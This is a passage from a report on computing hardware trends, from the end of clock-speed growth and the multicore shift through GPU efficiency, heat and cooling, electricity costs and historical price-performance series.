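| 2011 to 2015 | under 12% | over 6 years |
| From 2015 | 3.5% | 20 years |

Even the later rates probably overstate how quickly a single core improved. *CPU DB* reports that scores on one SPEC program rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware because of better compilers, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. Many recent scores also come from compilers that automatically spread the work over several cores.

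Transistor counts kept to their earlier trend. In *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years*, Jani (2021) tracks their rise from 2,300 to 54 billion, which works out to a doubling every two years. Most of the added transistors now go into more cores, as Rupp notes in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*. The shift to more cores is even more obvious in supercomputers. The core count of the world's fastest machine rose from 140 to 10.6 million in little more than two decades, according to Hatfield (2019) in *Supercomputer trend data*.

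The sources differ slightly on the date of the break. Hennessy and Patterson put the slowdown in performance at 2003, and the National Research Council puts it at about 2004. *CPU DB* says that clocks stagnated from 2000, but a caption in the same article gives 2005. These differences hardly matter, since growth slowed over several years. However, the sources' broad agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them are related. Mark Horowitz of Stanford curated the National Research Council's data, Rupp extended a chart that Horowitz and others had compiled, and *CPU DB* comes from a Stanford group that had collected such data for three decades. Only Hennessy and Patterson's SPEC series is largely separate evidence.

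The Shape of Code's *Median system cpu clock frequency over last 15 years* (2024) points out that charts of this kind also follow vendors' announcements of their fastest chips, while many customers buy something cheaper. The charts leave out price too. Someone who bought six cores in 2010 for the price of one in 2003 got far more computation per dollar, even though each core's clock was barely faster.

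### Intel changes course

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to its latest Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a related server chip. It would instead concentrate on putting two cores on each chip, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Intel drops products, refocuses on “dual core”* (2004). The change brought its dual-core designs forward by 12 to 18 months, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*. Later that year Intel gave up on a 4 GHz Pentium 4, eWeek reported.

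Tejas would reportedly have drawn around 100 watts. Paul Otellini, Intel's president, attributed the change of course to "thermal considerations". In CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*, he said, "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W."

Intel's public statements were not entirely consistent. A spokesman quoted by IT World Canada said engineering difficulties had nothing to do with the cancellation and dual-core chips made more business sense. Otellini denied that Intel's new 90-nanometre manufacturing process had a power problem. Some analysts could not reconcile this denial with his talk of a "power wall", according to Internet News' *Intel's Menu Chocked with Dual-Core, Mobile Chips*.

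Evidence from before the cancellation is better, because Intel then had less reason to defend its decisions. In October 2003 Shekhar Borkar, Intel's director of circuit research, wrote that power would become prohibitive if the industry continued as it had. *Challenges and Opportunities in Continuing Moore's Law* (Borkar, 2003) compared two Intel processors. A Pentium 4 at 2.4 GHz drew 60 to 70 watts. The Centrino laptop processor did about the same integer work at 1.6 to 1.7 GHz and drew 22 watts. Its design did more in each cycle, and it used about a third of the energy.

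Heat was one obstacle to faster clocks, and the limit on shortening pipeline stages was another. Much of the earlier growth in clock speed came from dividing the work into shorter stages, like the stations of an assembly line. The 386 had two stages, and the last Pentium 4s had more than 30. According to the National Research Council, a clock cycle lasted as long as 60 to 90 switching delays of a standard logic gate at the end of the 1980s, but only 12 to 25 by 2003 and 2004. *CPU DB* estimates that with faster transistors alone, processors in 2012 would have run at only about 500 MHz. Each stage has to contain some useful logic, so designers couldn't have kept shortening the cycle for much longer even without the heat problem.

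Hennessy and Patterson give another cause besides power. Processors had long gained speed by finding instructions in a program that did not depend on one another and running them at the same time. Finding more of these took ever more circuitry. Intel's engineers had a rule of thumb, Pollack's rule, that performance grows with the square root of the number of transistors in a core, so doubling the transistors gives only about 40% more speed.

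These explanations all predict a break at about the same time, so the dates alone cannot distinguish between them. The case for heat as the main cause rests on the physics, on documents such as Borkar's, and on the National Research Council's judgement that power was the main reason clock speeds stopped rising.

### Why two slow cores can use less energy than one fast one

A chip's switching power is its capacitance times the square of its voltage times its clock speed, CV²f. A core that has to run only half as fast can work at a lower voltage. Suppose two cores replace one, and each runs at half the clock speed and 0.7 of the voltage. With the original core's values set to 1:

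one core: 1 × 1² × 1 = 1

two cores: 2 × 0.7² × 0.5 = 0.49

If the work divides evenly, the pair does as much per second as the original while using about half the power. The heat is spread over twice the area, so heat per unit of area falls to about a quarter.

All of the energy saving comes from lowering the voltage. At an unchanged voltage the second line would be 2 × 1² × 0.5 = 1, and the buyer would have paid for twice the silicon without saving energy. So the method works well only while the voltage can still be lowered. A chip that starts at 0.7 volts and needs at least 0.5 can take roughly this step once. Splitting the work again, over four cores at a quarter of the clock speed, would save no more energy.

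Leakage also reduces the gain, because two cores have twice as many transistors to leak. Suppose leakage is 30% of switching power in the original core, and the leakage current of each transistor stays the same at the lower voltage. Total power then falls from 1.3 to 0.91 times the original switching power, a saving of 30% instead of the 51% without leakage.

Manufacturers can also save energy by making each core simpler. In a comparison cited by the National Research Council and adjusted for differences in manufacturing technology, the Pentium 4 was about 6 times faster than Intel's i486 of 1989 but drew 23 times the power. Six i486-style cores would therefore match the Pentium 4's total output for about a quarter of the power. Borkar similarly estimated in 2003 that two small processors could do 70% to 80% more work than one, while a single processor twice the size would do only 40% more.

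The National Research Council expected simplification to cut energy per instruction by at most about tenfold from the Pentium 4's level, beyond which performance would fall faster than energy. Both methods also need programs that can use many cores, and most programs in 2004 could not. Researchers had argued for multicore chips since the mid-1990s, but few people had a reason to rewrite their software while single cores were improving by 50% a year.

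### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how much the serial part of a program matters. Let P be the share of a program's running time that can be spread over N cores, while the rest has to run on one:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − P) + P/N)

Take a program that is 95% parallel. On 16 cores:

1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95/16) = 1 ÷ 0.109 ≈ 9.1

On 1,000 cores:

1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95/1,000) = 1 ÷ 0.051 ≈ 19.6

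The second machine has more than 60 times as many cores as the first but runs this program only about twice as fast. Because the program is 95% parallel and the serial 5% takes just as long on any number of cores, it can never run more than 20 times faster than on one core. The National Research Council calculates that even a program that is 99% parallel runs only 72 times faster on 256 cores.

John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with larger computers usually solve larger problems. If the parallel part of the same program grows 1,000-fold while the serial part stays the same size, 1,000 cores can do about 950 times as much work in the time one core took to run the original. This describes weather simulation well, because a faster machine allows a finer grid, but it does not help someone who wants the same spreadsheet to open sooner. The National Research Council doubted that most software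 would escape its serial bottlenecks.

Most graphics work can be done in parallel. A high-definition image has about two million pixels, and a program can usually work out the colour of one without knowing the colour of the next. Matrix multiplication can be split up in the same way. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices produces about 16.8 million numbers, each of which is a sum of 4,096 products and can be calculated without knowing the others.

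Training a neural network is not perfectly parallel. Each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so the steps have to run in order. But nearly all the arithmetic within a step is matrix multiplication, and developers can make each step larger by processing more text at once, which is Gustafson's way out. (Spreading the work over thousands of chips adds delays for communication between them.)

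### How a GPU works in parallel

A conventional core uses much of its silicon to finish one sequence of instructions quickly. It predicts which way the program will branch, reorders instructions and keeps recent data in large, fast memories called caches. A GPU omits most of this hardware and uses the space for arithmetic.

A GPU program consists of many threads, short sequences of instructions that each handle one piece of the data, such as a pixel or a few entries of a matrix. On NVIDIA's chips, threads run in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction at the same time on different numbers. The chip fetches and decodes the instruction once for the whole group, so it needs less energy and silicon for control per calculation.

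The H100 has 132 processing blocks, each with 128 general-purpose units for FP32 arithmetic, or 16,896 in all. Each unit can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle:

16,896 units × 2 operations × 1.98 × 10^9 cycles per second ≈ 67 trillion FLOP/s

This is the chip's FP32 peak. The chip's clock is slower than a 2003 Pentium 4's, so its speed comes from doing tens of thousands of operations at once.

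Memory is slow for a GPU too, and a thread may wait hundreds of cycles for a number to arrive. Each of the H100's blocks therefore keeps up to 2,048 threads ready. When one group of 32 waits, the block switches to another group whose data have arrived. A single thread takes a long time to finish, but the arithmetic units stay busy. In 2003, Borkar recommended a milder version of this switching for ordinary processors.

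GPUs do badly on irregular work. If half the threads in a group take one branch of a program and half take the other, the group must run the branches in turn, and half its units do nothing useful during each one. A program with few threads leaves most of the chip idle. Borkar and Chien (2011) write in *The Future of Microprocessors* that GPUs reach high speeds when an application has "a compatible parallel structure".

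### Forecasts from 2011: dark silicon and specialised chips

By 2011 multicore chips were standard, and researchers were asking how long additional cores could replace faster ones. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) gave a pessimistic answer in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*. They combined industry projections of transistor size, speed and power from the 45-nanometre generation to 8 nanometres with data from real processors on how much area and power a core needs for a given performance. They also modelled how fast a set of parallel test programs would run on different arrangements of cores, including GPU-like ones. They then used the combined model to find the best design for each program and generation within a fixed chip area and power.

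Even with the best design, 21% of the chip would have to stay switched off at 22 nanometres, and more than half at 8 nanometres. The forecast was that the average program would run only 7.9 times faster by 2024, a gain of about 17% a year. Doubling performance in each of the five generations would have made it 32 times faster.

General programs did no better. Performance in the SPEC series grew by less than 12% a year from 2011 and by only 3.5% a year from 2015. The comparison is loose because the model covered parallel programs, while most SPEC integer programs are largely serial. But it suggests that people running ordinary software gained little from the additional cores.

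GPUs improved much more than the model forecast. Epoch AI found that the FP32 speed of AI chips doubles every 2.3 years, which would give about a 50-fold gain in 13 years. Part of this gain came from using more power, which the model assumed was fixed. Large GPUs of 2011 drew roughly a third of the H100's 700 watts, and adjusting for that leaves about a 17-fold gain, still twice the forecast. The programs also differed, since matrix multiplication has far more parallelism than the average test program. Shorter number formats and dedicated matrix units, which the model did not cover, added further gains for AI.

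Borkar and Chien's forecast from the same year holds up better, at least in its direction. They called energy the "fundamental limiter" of processor performance and expected it to force designers to use large-scale parallelism and specialised units. They started with a desktop chip of about 100 square millimetres and a power limit of 65 watts. The chip would draw almost 90 watts if filled entirely with logic, but under 10 if filled entirely with cache, which switches much less often. Intel's dual-core chip of the time stayed within the limit by combining 50 million logic transistors with 6 megabytes of cache.

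By 2018, they estimated, the same power would support only three times as many logic transistors, although the chip would have room for many more. Six large cores could then do about 6 times as much work as the two cores of 2008, assuming clock speeds doubled. Thirty small cores could do about 13 times as much, but the industry expected a 30-fold gain. To get closer, designers would have to run small cores at very low voltages or build circuits for particular tasks, which can be 50 to 500 times as energy-efficient as general-purpose ones.

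In 2011 the National Research Council put the typical cost of designing a specialised chip at $20 million to $50 million, before any manufacturing. A $30 million design adds $3,000 to the cost of each chip if a company sells 10,000, but only $30 if it sells a million.

Specialized chips also used to become outdated quickly. Borkar and Chien noted that software developers had little reason to adapt their programs to a specialized chip when ordinary processors might soon overtake it. If ordinary processors improved by 52% a year, a chip with a fivefold advantage would lose it in less than four years, but if they improved by 3.5% a year, the advantage would last 47 years.

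## Energy measurements: efficiency kept rising while heat became concentrated

The energy a computer uses per operation has fallen since the 1940s, and it continued to fall, more slowly, after voltages levelled off. In the fastest chips, operations per second grew faster than energy per operation fell, so each new chip tends to give off more heat than the last. People commonly confuse these two trends when they claim that computing stopped becoming more energy-efficient around 2005.

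### Koomey's law

The longest record of efficiency, in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011), runs from 1946 to 2009. The researchers divided the number of computations a machine could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. They took most of their performance figures from a history of computing by the economist William Nordhaus and combined them with measurements of each machine's power. Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years, a rise of 55% a year and about a trillionfold over the whole period. The trend became known as Koomey's law.

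The energy efficiency of vacuum-tube computers doubled every 1.35 years between 1946 and 1958. Heat made tubes unreliable, and the smaller tubes and lower currents that made computers faster also saved power. Around 1960, as transistor computers reached the market, the most efficient machines used about a hundredth as much energy per computation as the least efficient. The efficiency of personal computers doubled every 1.52 years from 1975 to 2009. Their speed doubled about as quickly, so the electrical power a single computer used at full load hardly changed.

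Efficiency growth slowed near the end of the 63-year trend. Koomey later reanalyzed the same data and found that efficiency had doubled only every 2.6 years after 2000, as he recounts in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*. Growth had fallen from about 54% to 31% a year, so efficiency rose 11-fold from 2000 to 2009, compared with almost 50-fold at the earlier rate. The slowdown was easy to miss in the original regression because only four of those years had data on more than a few machines, and machines from the same year differed by a factor of two or three. A 2015 follow-up by Koomey and Naffziger put the doubling time at 2.5 years, according to AI Impacts' *Electrical efficiency of computing*.

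Koomey (2017), in *Our analysis of the electricity intensity of networks was published last month*, attributes the slowdown to the end of voltage reductions. This is roughly consistent with the physics. With a new generation of transistors every two years, Dennard scaling would double the work per joule about every 1.3 years, while shrinking transistors at a fixed voltage would double it every four years. Koomey's two rates both fall between these, as expected if voltages fell, but by less than Dennard scaling requires.

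All these figures describe computers running at full load. In 2011 a typical business server came close to full load only 5% to 15% of the time, so its real efficiency depended heavily on how much power it used while idle. Peak-load efficiency is a better measure for AI training, because a training run keeps its chips busy for weeks.

### Supercomputers

The Green500 ranks the supercomputers on the TOP500 list by speed per watt. Operators measure speed and power while the machine solves a very large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. KAIROS, a small system in Toulouse, led the June 2026 list with 73.3 billion FLOP/s per watt, according to TOP500 (2026). That is about 14 picojoules per operation.

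The same table lists KAIROS at 3.05 × 10^15 FLOP/s and 46 kilowatts, or only 66 billion FLOP/s per watt. For Capella, a machine in Dresden, the listed speed and power give 54 billion, compared with an official 68 billion. The official figures are probably higher because operators can submit a separate run tuned for efficiency. The ranking therefore reflects a machine's efficiency when its operators try to save power, and its everyday efficiency may be 10% to 20% lower.

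Complete machines are less efficient than their chips' datasheets suggest. The H100's tensor cores have a 64-bit peak of 67 trillion FLOP/s, or 96 billion per watt at the chip's rated 700 watts. Otus, a system in Paderborn built from H100s, reaches 68 billion per watt, almost 30% less, because the other processors and the network also use power and the arithmetic units sometimes wait for data. Large machines tend to do slightly worse. El Capitan, an American system with more than 11 million cores, reaches 60.9 billion per watt, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025).

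The efficiency record rose by less than 1% between November 2024, when the German system JEDI held it at 72.7 billion FLOP/s per watt (TOP500, 2024), and June 2026. The top eight systems on the 2026 list all use NVIDIA GPUs of the H100's generation, which dates from 2022. NVIDIA has since used the space on its chips for circuits that handle the short number formats AI needs. The 64-bit speed of its best GPUs peaked with the H100, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a study of datasheets from 2007 to 2025.

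The Green500 is a poor guide to the energy use of AI. On a test that allows shorter number formats for much of the work, El Capitan runs 9.2 times as fast as on the standard test, IT-Online reports. If it drew the same power, its efficiency would rise to about 560 billion FLOP/s per watt.

Conventional processors can also do 64-bit arithmetic efficiently. LineShine, a Chinese machine that took first place on the TOP500 in June 2026 and kept it in November, uses no GPUs. Each of its processors has 304 cores running at 1.55 GHz, about half the clock speed of a 2003 Pentium 4. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) reports 60.3 trillion FLOP/s per processor at 690 watts, or 87 billion FLOP/s per watt, which is within 10% of the H100's figure.

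### GPU efficiency from datasheets

Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit FLOP/s per watt of each year's best NVIDIA datacenter GPU grew by 55.4% a year between 2007 and 2025, doubling every 1.57 years. That is the same doubling time Koomey first reported for 1946 to 2009, but the match alone doesn't establish that GPUs brought the old trend back.

Part of the growth came from changing the arithmetic, though. GPUs before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so the study uses their 32-bit speed instead. The arrival of 16-bit units in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017 then raised 16-bit speed by roughly a factor of ten. Spread over 18 years, a single tenfold gain adds almost 14% a year:

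10^(1/18) ≈ 1.136

1.554 ÷ 1.136 ≈ 1.37

Without the introduction of tensor cores, efficiency would have grown by about 37% a year, still faster than Koomey's rate for computers after 2000. Tensor cores provided a one-time gain to anyone who could use them. Memory bandwidth per watt on these GPUs grew by only 19.4% a year, so tasks that depend on memory gained far less.

Epoch AI's estimate is lower, at 40% a year according to Rahman in 2024, and its *AI energy use* gave roughly the same figure in 2026. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why their growth rates are higher. They include only NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs, whereas Epoch AI includes any chip used to train notable models, along with others clearly made for machine learning. They also switch to tensor-core speeds as soon as a chip has tensor cores, so their growth rates include the jump in speed from one kind of unit to the other.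 Epoch AI analyses the two kinds separately, which keeps the jump out of its trend.

The paper gives these reasons for differences in speed and price, and does not compare figures per watt. But the second reason probably explains much of the efficiency gap too, since removing the tenfold jump lowers the 55% figure to about Epoch AI's estimate. The lower figure is therefore safer for forecasting.

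Even 40% a year looks high for the most recent chips, if the number format stays the same. The table compares the H100 with the B300, NVIDIA's top GPU of 2025. The B300's 16-bit speed is assumed to be half its 8-bit speed, the usual ratio.

| | H100 (2022) | B300 (2025) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power, watts | 700 | 1,100 | 1.6 |
| 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | 989 | 2,250 | 2.3 |
| 16-bit speed per watt, trillion FLOP/s | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
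| Speed in shortest format, trillion FLOP/s | 1,979 (8-bit) | 14,000 (4-bit) | 7.1 |
| Speed per watt in shortest format, trillion FLOP/s | 2.8 | 12.7 | 4.5 |

Efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic grew by about 13% a year over these three years, compared with 65% a year for a user who could move from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic. These figures compare only two chips, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to infer some of the B300's figures from an eight-GPU system. Still, most of the recent gain depends on shorter number formats, and they consider it implausible that formats can keep shrinking.

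Datasheet efficiency, the rated speed divided by the rated power, also makes real work look more efficient than it is, though it works for comparing one chip with another. The rated power is the thermal design power, the amount of heat that the manufacturer tells system builders to plan for, and is often only about two-thirds of the most a chip can draw. The rated speed assumes a boosted clock that the chip can sustain only briefly before it exceeds its thermal design power.

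### Heat per chip and per square centimetre

NVIDIA's top datacenter GPU had a rated power of 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025. The trend fitted through the intervening years is 8.6% a year, and it follows from the two growth rates behind it:

growth in power = growth in speed ÷ growth in efficiency = 1.687 ÷ 1.554 ≈ 1.086

The rise in chip power has accelerated, to 16% a year between the H100 and the B300. AMD's competing 2025 chip, the MI355X, is rated at about 1,400 watts. The best server processors of that year draw between a third and a half as much power as the B300. That is still far above the roughly 130 watts at which ordinary processors levelled off in the 2000s.

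Across all 102 GPUs in the dataset, rated power grew by only 4.6% a year. A card that plugs into a standard expansion slot can receive about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 models are rated between 200 and 300 watts. NVIDIA exceeds that limit by mounting its top chips on special modules with their own power supply.

Heat per unit of area rose much less than heat per chip because the chips also grew. The 2007 GPU, the Tesla C870, had a chip of about 484 square millimetres and gave off 35 watts per square centimetre. The H100 gives off 86 watts per square centimetre. The B300 joins two large pieces of silicon in one package. If each is as big as the H100's chip, the B300 gives off about 68 watts per square centimetre, less than the H100, even though the whole package gives off 57% more heat. All three values are averages that include the memory's power, and parts of a chip run much hotter than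 the average.

Total power rose 6.4-fold over 18 years, while heat per square centimetre roughly doubled. NVIDIA added most of the power by using more silicon, which the buyer pays for.

### Heat per rack and liquid cooling

Data centres keep their servers in racks, steel cabinets about as tall as a door frame. A rack of ordinary servers might draw 10 kilowatts. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack, which reached customers around the start of 2025, holds 72 GPUs and draws about 120 kilowatts. In March 2025 the company announced a rack for 2027 that would draw 600 kilowatts.

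For a cabinet 0.6 metres wide, 1.1 metres deep and 2.2 metres tall, the volume is 1.45 cubic metres, so the GB200 rack's heat per unit of volume is:

120 kW ÷ 1.45 m³ ≈ 83 kW per cubic metre

The ordinary rack gives off about 7 kilowatts per cubic metre. A 600-kilowatt rack of the same size would give off more than 400.

Chips take up very little of the rack's volume. An H100 chip is less than a millimetre thick and produces 700 watts of heat in about 0.65 cubic centimetres of silicon, or about a gigawatt per cubic metre. The rack average is less than a ten-thousandth of that. The remaining space holds circuit boards, cables, power supplies and cooling equipment, and engineers can pack racks more tightly only if they find a more compact way to carry the heat away.

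Air takes up a lot of room. Warming a cubic metre of it by one degree absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules, so if the air may warm by 15 degrees on its way through the rack, removing 120 kilowatts requires:

120 ÷ (1.2 × 15) ≈ 6.7 cubic metres of air per second

That airflow, spread evenly over the front of the cabinet, would move at 5 metres per second, and the air would have to move much faster through the gaps between components. The 10-kilowatt rack needs only a gentle draught of 0.4 metres per second. A 600-kilowatt rack would need 25 metres per second, the speed of a storm wind.

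Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. With the same 15-degree rise, 1.9 litres of water per second would carry away 120 kilowatts. In the GB200 rack, liquid flows through metal plates pressed against the processors, while fans cool some of the smaller parts. Liquid cooling allows shorter connections between GPUs, which speeds up communication, but the data centre must have pipes, pumps and equipment to cool the liquid again. An older building designed for 10-kilowatt racks may have neither the plumbing nor the electrical supply for such a rack.

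### Computation per cubic metre

Heat and computation per unit of volume can be compared as far back as the first electronic computers. ENIAC, the American machine announced in 1946, was about 30 metres long, 2.4 metres tall and 0.9 metres deep, and its cabinets took up about 68 cubic metres. It drew about 150 kilowatts and could do 5,000 additions a second. The GB200 rack has a peak of about 1.8 × 10^17 16-bit floating-point operations a second.

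| | ENIAC | GB200 rack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second per cubic metre | 74 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1.7 × 10^15 |
| Energy per operation, joules | 30 | 6.7 × 10^-13 | 1 / (4.5 × 10^13) |
| Heat per cubic metre, kilowatts | 2.2 | 83 | 38 |

The operations are not equivalent, because ENIAC added ten-digit decimal numbers, which are much more precise than 16-bit ones. The modern figure is also a peak. But even after a hundredfold correction, computation per cubic metre would have risen more than ten-trillion-fold, while heat per cubic metre rose only 38-fold. If engineers had packed components more tightly without cutting the energy each operation uses, a rack as fast as the modern one would need more power than the whole world generates.

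Comparing two machines is enough to show the scale of the change, but not to establish a steady growth rate. The comparison also depends on whether the volume includes the data centre's pumps, power equipment and aisles, which can take up more space than the racks.

### Electricity as a share of cost

At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100's electricity over four years costs $2,450, or 8% of its purchase price. A dollar of electricity buys about 2 × 10^19 FLOP at 40% utilisation, roughly twelve times what a dollar of hardware provides. At these prices, buyers therefore save far more from a lower chip price than from better energy efficiency.

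Electricity's share of the cost has fallen over time. The power of NVIDIA's top GPUs grew by 8.6% a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues find that their launch prices grew by 22.7%. At a constant electricity price, the cost of powering such a GPU for a given number of hours therefore fell by more than 11% a year relative to its purchase price, or about ninefold over 18 years.

The 8% counts only the GPU's own electricity. If the rest of the server, the network and the cooling doubled the power per chip, the electricity would cost $4,900, or 16% of the chip's price. At twenty cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost a third of the chip's price. The share also depends on the seller's profit. If competition cut the chip's price to $10,000, the same electricity bill for the GPU alone would be 25% of the price instead of 8%.

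Because electricity is cheap relative to hardware, owners also have a reason to keep old chips. Once an H100 is paid for, it is worth running as long as its electricity costs less than buying and powering a new chip to do the same work. Electricity makes up about one-thirteenth of the H100's four-year cost of hardware and power, so replacing it would save money only once new chips made computation about 13 times cheaper. At the 49% annual improvement that Epoch AI estimates for 2023 to 2025, that would take about six and a half years, or about five if the rest of the system doubles the power. Repairs and rent for the space would shorten both periods.

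This changes when a data centre cannot get more power, because old chips then take up electricity that more efficient ones could use to do more work. Replacing H100s with B300s would give about 45% more 16-bit computation from the same power, and several times more for work that can use 4-bit numbers. An owner in that position may retire chips years before the savings on electricity bills would justify it.

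## Historical price series: computing per dollar from the 1940s to the 2010s

Since the 1940s, the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about tenfold every five years measured in instructions, and about tenfold every eight years measured in floating-point operations. Growth was slow from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, very fast for the next two decades, and then slower again, although economists disagree about how much of the last slowdown was real. The evidence consists of lists of old machines with their speeds and prices, and most researchers have used the same few lists.

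### From pencil and paper to the PC

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) contains the longest series, which runs from hand calculation in 1850 to Dell computers in 2006. Nordhaus collected speeds and prices for 253 devices and linked several measures of computing power end to end, because no single test suits both an adding machine and a PC. He used addition time for machines up to about 1944, then formulas based on speed and memory, then instructions per second, and from the 1990s scores on the SPEC test programs. One unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80.

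One of the formulas comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* included a table of historical computers that many later researchers reused:

computing power = information per operation ÷ average time per operation

average time = (7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8

The person with the pencil takes an average of (7 × 7 + 80) ÷ 8, or about 16 seconds. The information per operation grows with the length of the numbers and, much more slowly, with the size of the memory.

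Errors can build up when one measure is linked to the next, so Nordhaus checked the end of the chain directly. A colleague had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By Moravec's formula, the computer was 4.7 × 10^11 times as fast as a person, compared with 4.1 × 10^11 in the linked index. The 15% difference is tiny next to a rise of more than eleven orders of magnitude. However, the check covers only simple arithmetic, and modern computers do much that nobody could have attempted by hand.

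Nordhaus then calculated the cost of using each machine. He assumed 10% real interest, 10% depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, and added estimated operating costs. His series is therefore closer to operations per dollar than to price-performance. A data centre may run a chip for more than four times as many hours, but because he assumed the same hours for every machine, using a higher figure would change the level of the series and not its growth.

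After adjusting for inflation, computing in 2006 cost about one seven-trillionth of what it did in 1850. Almost all of that fall came after 1944, the most likely year for a break in the trend according to a statistical test. The table converts the logarithmic rates for each period to ordinary annual growth.

| Period | Growth in computing per dollar, per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
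| Before 1945 | under 1% | no clear trend |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 5.1 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 5.4 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 6.3 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 10.7 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 3.1 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 3.8 years |

Because growth was so uneven, the average rate depends heavily on the starting year. From 1850, it is about 20% a year. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier version of the study, gives 30% to 35% from 1900. The most quoted figure, 55% a year from 1940, comes from the 2001 version.

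Nordhaus could not establish exactly when progress slowed in the 1960s and 1970s, or why. Some of the unevenness may come from the mix of machines. An IBM supercomputer of 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell PC of 2004. If the machines on a list shift from large to small over a decade, computing per dollar will appear to jump even if each type improved steadily.

His prices also cover whole computers, which contain more and more that has nothing to do with calculation. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 cost $218, while the Dell PC built around it cost $809. The extras matter little over long periods, since he estimates that removing them would change the price decline over four decades from 45% a year to 48%.

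### Other series and their shared data

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University published a study of whole brain emulation, which means simulating a brain in software. They used John McCallum's list of processor prices and speeds to estimate when the hardware might become affordable. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports their results in its review *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). Instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 5.9). FLOP/s per dollar, measured on a test that solves linear equations, grew more slowly, increasing tenfold every 7.7 years (interval 6.5 to 9.2).

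Over 60 years, the first rate gives a gain of about 50-billion-fold and the second about 60-million-fold, a difference of more than 800-fold. The second rate is the better guide for AI, but it still describes general-purpose machines, few of which had much floating-point hardware in the early decades.

In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI and Rieber (2014) examined the futurist Ray Kurzweil's claim that every aspect of information technology grows exponentially. They extended a data set by the researchers Koh and Magee to 2014. In it, instructions per second per dollar grew by 14.2 orders of magnitude over 74 years, or tenfold about every five years. From 2000 to 2014 they grew tenfold every four years, although AI Impacts noticed what looked like a sharp drop in the last few years.

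These results agree well, but they are not independent. Koh and Magee took most of their data from Moravec, and so did Nordhaus in 2001. For the 2007 version, Nordhaus took speeds up to 2003 from McCallum's list, which Sandberg and Bostrom also used. A mistake in either source could affect several studies. In 2015, AI Impacts still listed checking Moravec's data as future work.

A fourth source, Wikipedia's table of the cost of a billion FLOP/s by year, does seem to be separate. It shows a tenfold gain every 3.9 years, twice as fast as Sandberg and Bostrom's floating-point series. AI Impacts called the table "dubious". It had few citations and only two entries from before 1990. Its 2015 price was less than a tenth of the lowest price AI Impacts could find, and half an hour of searching failed to confirm it. For the long-run trend, AI Impacts relied on Sandberg and Bostrom, who had hundreds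 of data points from before 1990.

Even poor data can give a good long-run average. If computing per dollar grew by twelve orders of magnitude in 60 years, it grew tenfold every five years on average. A tenfold error in the first or last price would change that period only to 4.6 or 5.5 years. AI Impacts also found that the price scale on the main chart of Nordhaus's 2001 paper was off by about seven orders of magnitude compared with other sources. An error that multiplies every price by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, but it does make the chart unreliable for looking up what computing cost in a given year.

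However, growth has not kept to the average rate. Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues tested six of Koh and Magee's series, covering storage and communication as well as computation, and rejected a constant exponential growth rate for all six. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century, so these results partly reflect the break in the 1940s. But Nordhaus's figures for 1975 to 1995 show that the rate also changed more than fourfold within the age of electronic computers.

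### Did processor prices stop falling?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics used to publish a price index for microprocessors. The index fell 48% a year in 2000–2004 but only 6% a year in 2009–2013, and by 2014 it was hardly falling. Processors were still improving, so economists disputed whether the index was wrong.

The index appears to have followed the "matched-model" method, which compares a chip's price at one date with the same chip's price later. Suppose Intel sells a chip for $300 and a year later brings out one that is twice as fast, also for $300. If Intel cuts the old chip to $150, the index falls by half, as it should. If Intel leaves the old chip at $300, the index does not move, even though a buyer can now get twice the speed for the same price.

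*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) used Intel's price lists to show that the company became less likely to cut a desktop processor's list price soon after introducing it. Every desktop processor that Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year. The share dropped to about 60% for chips introduced from 2004 to 2009 and to about 20% for those introduced from 2010 to 2012. Outsiders can't tell whether Intel really stopped cutting prices or gave large customers discounts that never appeared on the list.

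To avoid the problem, Byrne and his co-authors used a "hedonic" regression, which compares different chips and adjusts for their quality. They measured quality by SPEC score and analysed two years at a time:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(SPEC score) + d × (1 in the second year, 0 in the first)

The value of d gives the change in price for a chip of constant performance. The preferred estimates use prices only from a chip's first four quarters on sale, because later list prices might hide discounts or belong to chips that hardly anyone still bought. The table shows average annual price changes.

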